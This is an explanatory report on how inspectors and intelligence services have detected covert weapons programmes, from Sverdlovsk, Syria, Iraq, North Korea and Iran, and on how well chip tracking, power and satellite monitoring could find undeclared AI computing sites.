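In April and May 1979 dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 two Soviet doctors presented this account in the United States. They described 79 intestinal cases, 64 of them fatal, and 17 nonfatal skin infections.

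The story was believable because much of it was true. Anthrax had occurred among livestock in the region since before the 1917 revolution, and animals had died of it south of the city that spring. The authorities had put up posters about uninspected meat and burned the meat they confiscated at checkpoints.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned for a ban on biological weapons, was the best-known Western scientist to take the story seriously. In 1980 the CIA asked him to examine its evidence, most of it second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, and he was unconvinced. An American academic who had lived in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak also told him that nothing extraordinary had happened. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001).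 He was wrong, but he kept asking Moscow to let independent scientists investigate on site.

Moscow chose to maintain the story. Hoffman published an internal Soviet note from December 1989 that recorded this decision but contained a hint that the military site might have been involved. Independent investigators could go to the city only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Meselson's team visited Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers rebuilt the list of victims from other sources. These were a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate the families, names on gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with survivors and relatives of the dead. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that they found 66 people who had died and 11 who had survived.

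The interviewers asked where each person had been in the days before falling ill. The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 victims. It mapped daytime workers to their workplaces, and pensioners, night workers and people on holiday to their homes. This placed 57 of the 66 in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from the military microbiology site, Compound 19, to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere.

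The team worked out the date from five victims who lived and worked in other parts of the city but had been attending army reserve classes at a base inside the strip. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first recorded illness came on 4 April. According to weather records from the city's airport, 2 April was the only day between those dates when the wind blew along the strip. It came from that direction in fewer than 2 per cent of the reports for the rest of the month. Farther along the same line, livestock had died in six villages, one of them 50 km away.

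This pattern is very strong evidence for an airborne release. Contaminated meat would have spread through shops, markets and kitchens, and there is no reason its victims would have fallen along the wind's path on one particular Monday. The team also got its evidence from families, vets and a weather archive in Colorado, so a single mistaken or dishonest source could not have produced the pattern.

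Russian critics were not persuaded. According to a rebuttal in the Meselson Archive, people went on falling ill for 69 days, although the wind changed the day after the supposed release and rarely blew in the original direction in April. But a short release could still cause a long outbreak, because anthrax spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before causing illness. If that wind direction was so rare, its match with the map is even less likely to be a coincidence.

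In 1998 a Russian general, Valentin Yevstigneyev, argued that the military could not have been responsible because nobody at the base had fallen ill. The official list of the dead includes five residents of Compound 19 and five from the army base next door.

### What the analysts knew

American intelligence analysts were right about the leak long before Meselson was. They first heard of the April 1979 outbreak that autumn, mainly through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt, so they did not suspect a leak from the start, although some accounts say they did. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* says the news stunned them. The first CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency reports, in October, treated an accident with a biological weapon as one possibility and called the evidence insufficient.

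The analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring. They found roadblocks and what looked like decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and a visit by the Soviet defence minister. By about March 1980 most of them saw a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, a declassified paper from that time, records that the department's analysts agreed weapons stocks were involved but saw too little evidence of current production.

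The analysts were wrong about some details. To explain why deaths continued for so long, they assumed that people who survived the cloud had later eaten infected meat. A CIA memorandum also cited as evidence the Soviet Union's almost exclusive use of soldiers to deal with the outbreak, but Meselson and colleagues found that soldiers had played little or no part in the medical response. The analysts had reached the right conclusion from partly faulty evidence, so Meselson's doubts were more reasonable than they look now.

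The map could not show what the anthrax was for. Meselson thought less than a gram of spores might have escaped, an amount that could have come from permitted vaccine work. American specialists thought pounds of spores must have escaped. Alibek later said that Compound 19 made anthrax on an industrial scale, and other former insiders said maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. Without these witnesses, the Soviet Union could have admitted the accident and still denied that it had a weapons programme.

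### The reactor at Dair Alzour

Syria started building a reactor near the Euphrates, in the eastern province of Dair Alzour, in about 2001. It was the same gas-cooled, graphite type as North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which has a distinctive outline. Syrian builders hid that outline with extra walls and a false roof, so the finished building looked like a plain box. Underground pipes carried cooling water from the river, and the site had no obvious fences or air defences.

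American analysts noticed the building on satellite images in 2005 but could not tell what it was for. They recognised it as a reactor in 2007, when Israel obtained photographs taken inside and at ground level during construction. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007, before the reactor had started. Syria cleared the wreckage within weeks and then put up a new building on the site.

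In 2005 the National Research Council judged that a state could hardly hide a plutonium-production reactor, because infrared sensors on satellites would detect its waste heat even if the building were disguised. This may still be true of a running reactor, but the one at Dair Alzour had not yet produced any heat.

IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and their swipe samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli bombs. The agency thought this unlikely because uranium munitions contain depleted uranium, and the particles' shape and chemistry did not fit either. A reactor of this type runs on natural uranium, but the particles could not prove that the building had contained one. The agency also considered the building's dimensions, its water supply and Syria's foreign purchases. In May 2011 it concluded that the building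 was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, and its Board reported Syria to the Security Council the following month.

For years Syria refused access to three other places that the agency thought were connected with the reactor. Inspectors took samples there in 2024. In September 2025 the agency reported that one of the three had yielded many particles of processed natural uranium, which were still detectable after the years of refused access. Some were consistent with converting ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step towards making fuel. Bashar al-Assad's government had fallen by then, and the new government let inspectors return for more samples but said it had no information that would explain the particles.

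### How much different plants give away

The strength of these signals depends on the enrichment process as well as the size of the plant. Albright and Hibbs report that an electromagnetic plant would need well over 50 megawatts of electricity to make 50 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. Scaling down the National Research Council's figures for a larger centrifuge plant gives about 60 kilowatts for the same output, less than an eight-hundredth as much. Even a centrifuge plant five times that size would use about as much power as a large commercial building, and far less than a large data centre.

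Plutonium plants also release more detectable material than centrifuge plants do. When workers dissolve used reactor fuel to extract plutonium, the fuel gives off krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is very hard to trap. An international group estimated for the IAEA in 1999 that air samplers could detect the krypton from even a small plant more than 100 km away. A centrifuge plant that made 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year might release only 0.01 to 1 gram of it, all as fine particles.

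The group also estimated what a network of 26 sampling stations could detect in the Middle East, where roughly 150,000 square kilometres were close enough to roads, power lines and towns to support a secret plant. The stations would be very likely to detect plutonium separation in 85 per cent of that area. They would be as likely to detect centrifuges in only 2 per cent of it, even at the highest estimated release.

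| Activity | From satellites | Heat and power | Traces at a distance | Traces inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor making 8 kg of plutonium a year | A large building, possibly disguised | About 30 megawatts of heat | Usually small, unless something goes wrong | Radioactive isotopes from used fuel |
| Plutonium separation | Little, if the plant is underground | No strong signal | Krypton-85, more than 100 km away | Plutonium and other reactor products |
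| Electromagnetic enrichment | Large halls and a heavy power supply | Tens of megawatts | More particles than from centrifuges | Enriched and extremely depleted uranium |
| Centrifuge enrichment | An ordinary industrial building | Tens to hundreds of kilowatts | Very few particles | Enriched and depleted uranium |
| Biological weapons production | A drug or feed factory, sometimes with bunkers | Normal for such a factory | Usually none; an outbreak after an accident | Microbes that may be natural or used for vaccines |

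Electromagnetic separation is also dirty. About 90 per cent of the uranium fed into a separator ends up on the inside of the machine, and workers have to take the machine apart and scrub it with acid to recover the metal. At Tarmiya, Davis and Kay saw massive air filters suited to catching particles from this process. Iraq had therefore chosen a method that produces unusually strong signals, but Tarmiya had not reached full production by 1991, so it gave off much less heat than its designers had planned.

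Biological weapons plants are the hardest to detect at a distance. They don't need unusual amounts of power, and the microbes in a sample may occur naturally nearby, as anthrax did around Sverdlovsk. Nuclear inspectors can recognise enriched uranium as man-made wherever they find it, but anthrax in a vaccine laboratory may have a permitted use.

An image may show a plant clearly without revealing its purpose. During the Gulf War, American analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. An aircraft diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment. The analysts still did not know what the plant made, but they now knew it was important, and heavy air raids on Tarmiya and its twin at Ash Sharqat followed.

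## Access beyond declared sites: the reforms and how they have fared

Swipe samples and satellite images only help inspectors if they can visit the places that look suspicious. In Iraq after 1991, the Security Council gave them that right. According to Baute, unannounced inspections became normal once the IAEA had a permanent presence in Baghdad, from August 1994. No other country had to accept such terms, so elsewhere the IAEA needed its members to agree to wider access.

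### Changes within the old agreements

In February 1992 the agency's Board confirmed that inspectors could ask for a special inspection of an undeclared location and could use information from other governments to decide where to look.

The Board also closed a gap in the rules on new plants. Under the original rule, called Code 3.1, a state normally had to send the agency a plant's design 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, so it could legally build and equip an entire enrichment plant before telling the agency. Under the modified rule, a state has to send the design as soon as it decides to build, according to the IAEA's report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

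Governments gradually became more willing to share intelligence. Baute says the Iraq team received a great deal of it after 1995, once national experts had seen that the team was technically strong and could keep a secret. From the end of 1999 the agency could also buy sharp satellite images commercially, so it no longer depended on what governments chose to show it. Baute found these images useful for preparing inspections but far from enough to establish whether nuclear work was going on.

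### North Korea: a refusal and a visit

In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two places at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear centre. Samples had already shown that the country's declared plutonium history was false, and waste stored at the two places might have shown how far off it was. American satellite images suggested that North Korea had buried and disguised one of the places. The Board looked at the images in a closed session and backed the request.

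North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the agency had no right to use a hostile country's intelligence. In March it announced that it was leaving the NPT, and in April the Board reported it to the Security Council, which imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production but put off the disputed inspection for years, until work on two promised power reactors was well advanced. That agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

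The inspectors had therefore done their job, and the Board learned much more from the refusal than Washington had from Israel's polite refusals, but the response failed. Since then the agency has never asked for a special inspection against a state's wishes, even in Syria, which kept it out of three suspect places for years.

In August 1998 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence had found a huge underground construction site at Kumchang-ri, about 40 km from Yongbyon, and suspected a secret reactor or plutonium plant. North Korea at first demanded $300 million for access. In March 1999 it agreed to let Americans in, while Washington sent food aid that officials insisted was unrelated.

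The team that went in May 1999 found a large, unfinished and empty network of tunnels. The State Department concluded that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a reactor like Yongbyon's. They were also poorly suited to separating plutonium, though North Korea could have adapted them. A second visit in May 2000 found no nuclear facility either.

Although North Korea had nine months' warning and could have removed equipment, it could not easily have reshaped the rock, so the clean result is better evidence than anything the Americans learned at Dimona. But the result covered only one site, and at about the same time North Korea was starting to enrich uranium elsewhere.

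### The Additional Protocol

Asking for a special inspection comes close to accusing a state of cheating, which is one reason the agency rarely does it. The Additional Protocol was meant to make it normal for inspectors to visit places outside their usual inspections. The groundwork took years, and *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) devotes the first of its three volumes to the period from 1991 to 1996. The Board approved the model text in May 1997. According to the IAEA, the protocol's main aim is to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities.

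As well as reporting its nuclear material, a state with a protocol must describe every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its research on making nuclear fuel, and the factories that produce centrifuge parts and other listed equipment. It must also report exports of such equipment, and the agency can compare these reports with what the buyer's government says. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), the state must also submit its ten-year plans for developing the nuclear fuel cycle.

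Inspectors can then visit places on these lists and some unlisted places. They must normally give at least 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a site for other inspection work, two hours is enough, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021).

| Location | Grounds for access | Minimum notice |
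|---|---|---|
| Any building on a declared nuclear site | To check that nothing undeclared is there | 2 hours during other inspection work, otherwise 24 |
| Uranium mines, and stores of exempted material or certain waste | To check that nothing undeclared is there | 24 hours |
| Declared workshops and laboratories away from nuclear sites | A question about the declaration, or an inconsistency in it | 24 hours |
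| Any other location the agency names | A question about the declaration, or an inconsistency in it | 24 hours |

Under these terms, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have gone behind the earth banks two hours after asking. But to visit Tarmiya, they would first have needed to know its location and have a reason to doubt Iraq's declaration.

Inspectors have the weakest rights at places that are not on any list, where a secret plant is most likely to be. At first they may only take environmental samples there, and they can use other methods only if the samples don't settle the question. A state that cannot let them in may offer access to a neighbouring place or another way to settle the matter. The agency must also ask for an explanation before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose.

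The state can ask for managed access at any location, to protect commercial secrets or information that would help somebody build a bomb. Inspectors have no general right to interview people or to look for weapons work that involves no nuclear material. In September 2005, after two and a half years of investigation in Iran, the agency told its Board that it needed to go beyond the protocol and have access to individuals, purchasing records and dual-use equipment.

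In South Korea, the protocol worked much as its drafters intended. It took effect there in February 2004. That August, the government reported that scientists at a state laboratory had secretly enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium with lasers in 2000, some of it to 77 per cent. South Korea had earlier refused the agency's request to visit the laser laboratory. The amount was trivial, but the new duty to declare such research and the prospect of visits led the government to disclose the work without a defector or a war forcing it to.

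The protocol is voluntary, however, and South Korea chose to accept it. The IAEA (2025) counted 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements as having a protocol in force at the end of June 2025. Brazil and Egypt were among those without one.

### Judging a country as a whole

The agency used to apply the same checks to the same kind of plant everywhere. It now evaluates each country as a whole every year. Analysts compare the state's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and information from other governments. They then list the ways the state could obtain material for a bomb, estimate how long each would take, and plan inspections to cover them.

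A country with a uranium mine, one power reactor and no enrichment plant could remove used fuel from the reactor and separate plutonium from it in a hidden plant. It could also send unreported ore to hidden centrifuges, which inspectors could not detect by counting fuel at the reactor. They would therefore also need to check the mine's output and what the country's engineering firms had been importing.

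From about 2012, some governments, most insistently Russia, objected that this method would let the agency single out states it distrusted, partly on the basis of intelligence from those states' rivals. The agency promised to rely on technical factors and to check outside information. The objection has some merit, because governments share intelligence when it suits them. But the old method had a worse bias, since it concentrated inspectors in countries with large civilian industries, such as Japan, Canada and Germany, regardless of how likely they were to cheat.

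For 2025 the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states, the same number as the year before. It was still evaluating 63 others that have both agreements, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Most of the 63 are under no particular suspicion. The agency can draw no conclusion about states with little or no nuclear material that still use an outdated exemption from most inspections.

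### Who found what in Iran

Iran has tested nearly all of these reforms. Exiles revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. Building it in secret did not in itself break the rules, because Iran was still under the old version of Code 3.1 and had not yet brought any uranium to the site. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, visited in February 2003 and saw about 160 finished centrifuges. Iran said it had developed them without testing one with uranium, a claim the agency's experts found very hard to believe.

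Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran where Iran admitted to making centrifuge parts, was an obvious place for such tests. Iran let inspectors see part of it in March 2003 and the rest in May, but refused to let them take swipes until August. By then workers had substantially altered the building, but the swipes still picked up enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye between 1998 and 2002.

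Some of the particles were highly enriched, and Iran said they had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad. In 2005, the agency compared them with particles on centrifuge parts from Pakistan and found that the evidence mostly supported this explanation, although the same samples had disproved another Iranian statement.

Intelligence services found Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the agency that it was building a new plant, apparently because it had learned that others knew about it. Four days later, the American, British and French leaders announced the discovery and said their services had watched the site for years. The plant's planned 3,000 centrifuges were far too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for about one bomb a year.

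Inspectors first went there in late October. Iran told them it had chosen the site in 2007, but satellite images showed building work between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Iran had signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it provisionally until February 2006. The pause in construction fits the idea that wider inspection rights discouraged secret building, though Iran had other reasons for caution in those years.

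Israel supplied a later lead in 2018, when its agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive and its prime minister then publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. By then Iran was applying the protocol again, under the 2015 nuclear agreement. Iran had not told inspectors about the warehouse, but they were able to enter it once they knew its location.

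The best example of inspectors finding something for themselves comes from Fordow, a plant they already visited. In January 2023 they arrived unannounced and noticed that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling them. Swipe samples then revealed uranium particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, when Iran had declared a maximum of 60. Iran blamed an unintended fluctuation, and the agency never found a stock at the higher level.

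Outsiders thus revealed the locations of the main secret sites, while inspectors did best at testing what Iran said about them. Intelligence could not have done that testing, because Iran could dismiss a foreign accusation much more easily than uranium found in dust at its own sites.

### Material nobody can verify

The United States left the 2015 agreement in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol and the modified Code 3.1. Since then inspectors have had no access to the workshops that make centrifuges, so they do not know how many Iran has.

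They could still count uranium at declared plants. Iran's stock on 13 June 2025, when Israel began its air strikes, included an estimated 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kg. The amount of uranium-235 in that stock, divided by the 25 kg in a significant quantity, comes to:

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 = 10.6 significant quantities

The United States joined the strikes on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In September Iran agreed to resume inspections, but it cancelled the agreement ten weeks later. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, in June and September. Inspectors would normally check such highly enriched material every month, according to the Associated Press (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot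 proceed while it is under threat*), but they have not done so for well over a year.

Iran declared the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started. In its November 2026 report, the agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored much of its most enriched uranium. Satellite images have shown regular traffic at the tunnel entrance, but not what the vehicles carry.

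Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the US president is threatening further attacks. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling" at the Board's meeting on 19 November (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran's argument is a serious one for the bombed sites, but it does not explain the access inspectors lost in 2021, or why they have been kept away from plants that the 2025 strikes missed. In June 2026 the IAEA listed 13 such facilities, three of them at Bushehr, and reported that it had no access to the other ten during the period covered.

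Even with full access, inspectors might not be able to account for all of Iran's uranium. If a tenth of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent were lost under rubble, about 44 kg would be missing, enough for roughly one bomb. The accounts would show the same gap if Iran had hidden that amount. In 2003, governments treated this kind of gap in Iraq's accounts as a hidden stockpile, though Iran's uranium certainly existed in June 2025 and, unlike Iraq's anthrax, does not spoil.

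### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, appears to have a much stronger rule. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state cannot refuse. The treaty's Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

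A challenge inspection can take five days to get from notice to entry. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. Once the team arrives, the state has up to 36 hours to bring it to the edge of the site and up to 108 hours to let it in, though inspectors can watch the exits for part of that time. Inside, the state may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and limit inspectors to rooms they pick at random. If it withholds full access, it has to make every reasonable effort to answer their concerns in another way.

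No member has ever used this right. A state that did would have to reveal some of what it knows, would anger the accused state and might face a challenge in return. If inspectors found nothing, the accused state could also cite the result as evidence of its innocence. No government asked for a challenge inspection even in Syria, which joined the treaty in 2013, although the treaty's inspectors doubted for a decade that its declaration was complete. The inspectors relied instead on special missions and repeated questions about the declaration.

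Challenge inspections may still have deterred some states from cheating, though there would be no record of it. But no state has requested one in almost thirty years, which gives a state planning to cheat less reason to fear one.

### Biological weapons: still no inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have given the treaty an inspectorate. The 2001 draft would have required declarations of certain laboratories and factories, routine visits to some of them, and investigations of suspected violations. Members argued constantly over protecting secrets. An earlier text from the negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, has square brackets around clauses on commercial and national security information, showing that their wording had not been agreed.

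On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defensive research. They were at least partly right about cheats, since a short visit to a reserve plant like Stepnogorsk might well have found a working civilian factory. However, inspectors exposed Iraq's programme largely by comparing declarations with import records and staff numbers, and without declarations they would have had nothing to check these against. Washington also had secret defensive work to protect. Six weeks after the rejection, the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small germ factory from commercial equipment.

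Governments did not seriously take up verification again until 2022, when they set up the current working group. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain in the speech how the system would work.

An AI system could plausibly search scientific papers, trade data and satellite images for anomalies, such as a large institute that publishes almost nothing. But the best evidence against Biopreparat was its military funding and chain of command, which no public data would have shown. Even if a search identified a laboratory worth visiting, the Biological Weapons Convention still gives nobody the right to visit it.

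### Whether the finders are keeping ahead

Baker's 2023 review compares how verification worked across three types of nuclear arms control agreement, including its politics and what it missed. It judges the strongest inspection systems favourably, and they have no known major failure. That judgement still holds after the events in Iran, because Iran had stopped applying the protocol four years before the strikes. But Iran's case also shows why the record makes these systems look more effective than they are. States that want a bomb can decline the protocol or stop applying it, so most states with one in force were never likely to cheat.

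Baker's more reassuring finding is that every known programme the older safeguards missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. But this finding is about detection, which does not always prevent a weapon, since North Korea built its bomb after inspectors had caught it.

New technology may also change the balance. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a race between states hiding nuclear work and those looking for it. They give the hiders' ability a score P and the finders' ability a score D, and follow the difference over time:

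RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

The relative advantage index (RAI) starts at 20 − 50 = −30, which means the finders are ahead. P then grows along an S-shaped curve, because companies keep improving AI for commercial reasons and AI may replace scarce expertise. D rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis, as they did after Iraq.

The outcome depends heavily on the numbers chosen. Suppose P follows the curve P(t) = 100 ÷ (1 + 4e^(−0.5t)), which levels off at 100, with t in years. P would pass a fixed D of 50 after 2.8 years, and raising D to 60 would delay this only to 3.6 years. But if P could never rise above 45, the hiders would never get ahead. Nobody can measure that ceiling, and Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organise thinking rather than a forecast.

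Allison and Herzog cite the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who expects states to have trouble fitting new technologies into nuclear programmes, as they often have before. They reply that general-purpose AI is different because so many people already know how to use it. They may be right about design and planning, but a state still has to obtain uranium and run the machines that enrich it, and inspectors look for both activities. In Iran, detection has mostly got worse since 2021, mainly because inspectors lost access, not because hiding became technically easier.

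## Finding undeclared computing sites

No treaty limits how much computing a state may devote to AI, so no inspectorate has yet had to search for an undeclared data centre. So far there are only proposals and some estimates of how well a search would work. Most of the proposals would monitor every AI site above a certain size, which would require someone to check that no such site had gone undeclared.

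In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight such proposals (a GPU is the type of chip that does most AI work). They divide the job into three tasks: ensuring that monitored chips do only permitted work, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first of these to fail as AI methods improve and a forbidden system needs less computing. Two of the proposals include no measures for finding hidden chips.

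### What a large site needs

Researchers usually express the size of an AI site in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. The chip draws up to 700 watts, but Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, allows about 1.6 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling.

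Computing sites vary enormously in how much power they draw. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 150 megawatts, which is on the scale of an electromagnetic enrichment plant. Two servers with 16 chips in total draw about 26 kilowatts, less than half as much as a small centrifuge plant.

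| What a site needs | Who could notice it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacturers, sellers and customs officers | Companies bought millions of them before any agreement |
| Electricity | The power company | Some other businesses also use power steadily |
| Cooling | Satellites and aircraft | Small sites use the same equipment as shops and hotels |
| Buildings | Satellites, and officials who issue permits | A modest site can fit into an ordinary building |
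| Staff | Informants and interviewers | Small sites need very few people |

The experts who went to Dimona and Obolensk had to work out what a plant was for, but an inspector looking for undeclared computing sites may not have to. If an agreement requires states to declare every large group of chips, an undeclared group is a violation whatever it is used for.

### Counting the chips

Chips are easiest to follow when they are new. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced ones. Three firms supply the special memory they need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print their finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a declared site and, in the worst case, governments could halt production. Iraq got around export controls partly by choosing an enrichment method whose main equipment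 the controls didn't cover. No state can currently do the same for advanced chips, because a secret factory could not make them.

This judgement covers only what is technically possible. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics cards and the politics, including how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

To account for chips that companies already own, inspectors would have to reconstruct past sales, much as the IAEA reconstructed past production in South Africa and North Korea. Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and to owners nobody has identified.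 These figures probably count H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since the total matches Epoch's figures for computing power.

A "traced" chip is one that a particular company probably bought, even if nobody has seen it. Epoch AI models most of the ownership shares from Nvidia's comments on its earnings, analysts' estimates and companies' capital spending. It also keeps a catalogue of large data centres, which it checks against permits, company documents and satellite images. Those sites hold only about 15 per cent of the total, or 3 million chips. The other 85 per cent are not missing, because the catalogue deliberately leaves out smaller sites, but an inspector could not use it to find them.

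Chips can go untraced without anyone hiding them. They may belong to a university or a small cloud company that no analyst follows, or they may be counting errors and not exist at all. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract chips owned by Oracle, an American cloud company, from its estimate for "other" owners. The error had inflated both that category and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents.

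Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace most of the 4.5 million chips and leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this remainder as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden site, but the ceiling is weak because the Oracle mistake alone was as large as the remainder. Similarly, measurement error at a big plutonium plant can exceed the material for several bombs. An inspectorate with the manufacturers' delivery records could account for chips much more accurately, because staff can count them individually.

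### Smuggled chips

The best evidence of chips escaping official control comes from American restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China, in force since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly 3 per cent of the world's total. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

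Epoch used two methods to estimate how many AI chips had been diverted to China. The first added up the chips described in indictments and press reports, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales. The methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, which is fairly close agreement for such rough data. Both depend on guesses about undetected diversion. Epoch's central guess is that reporters and officials have detected a quarter of the diverted chips, but it could not rule out 10 or 80 per cent.

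Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it surveyed Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved in court that the other 50,000 or so went to China, and Epoch AI allows that none may have. Like Iraq's unaccounted-for growth medium, the gap justifies further questions but does not show where the chips are.

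Sellers sometimes check deliveries themselves. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia required its own staff to inspect the installation, but Epoch still counts the 2,400 chips as smuggled.

The number of smuggled chips is a poor measure of how many secret data centres exist. Smugglers hide the chips from the US government, but reselling them is legal inside China, where reporters have found dozens of dealers offering them. Many buyers took only a few hundred at a time. If China joined an agreement, its companies could declare these chips like any others. The number is better evidence of how badly controls that rely on paperwork can fail when the goods are small, valuable and in demand.

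### What satellites can see

Satellites are the first tool for a state that doubts another's declaration, because it can use them without anyone's permission. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' AI computing without their help.

What distinguishes a data centre from above is mainly its cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten work through three sizes:

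| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Very unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled units on a roof or concrete pad | Much like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | About 100 kW | A few ordinary outdoor units | Like a large share of commercial buildings |

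Larger undeclared computing sites have cooling equipment that is unusual for buildings of their size. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. Companies rarely install cooling towers for loads below 5 to 10 megawatts because they cost too much, so sites below that range usually lack this sign. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from better angles, but the pictures show the same equipment, and the aircraft need access to the country's airspace.

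The boundary of 10 megawatts also rests on one experiment. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test, though they do not say how many there were. It missed all four of the smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are far too few to measure a detection rate. A program that could find half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time:

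0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25 per cent

The sample also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the boundary could lie anywhere in that gap, or detection could decline gradually across it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may already do better. The argument from cooling equipment is stronger than the experiment and puts the boundary at about the same size.

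The amount of computing a 10-megawatt site can run depends on its chips, so the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents will not always hold. On Parshall's figures, which include cooling, such a site could run about 6,000 H100s, or enough chips of one newer, liquid-cooled model to equal nearly 11,000 H100s. As chips improve, more computing will fit in sites that use too little power to be recognised by satellite.

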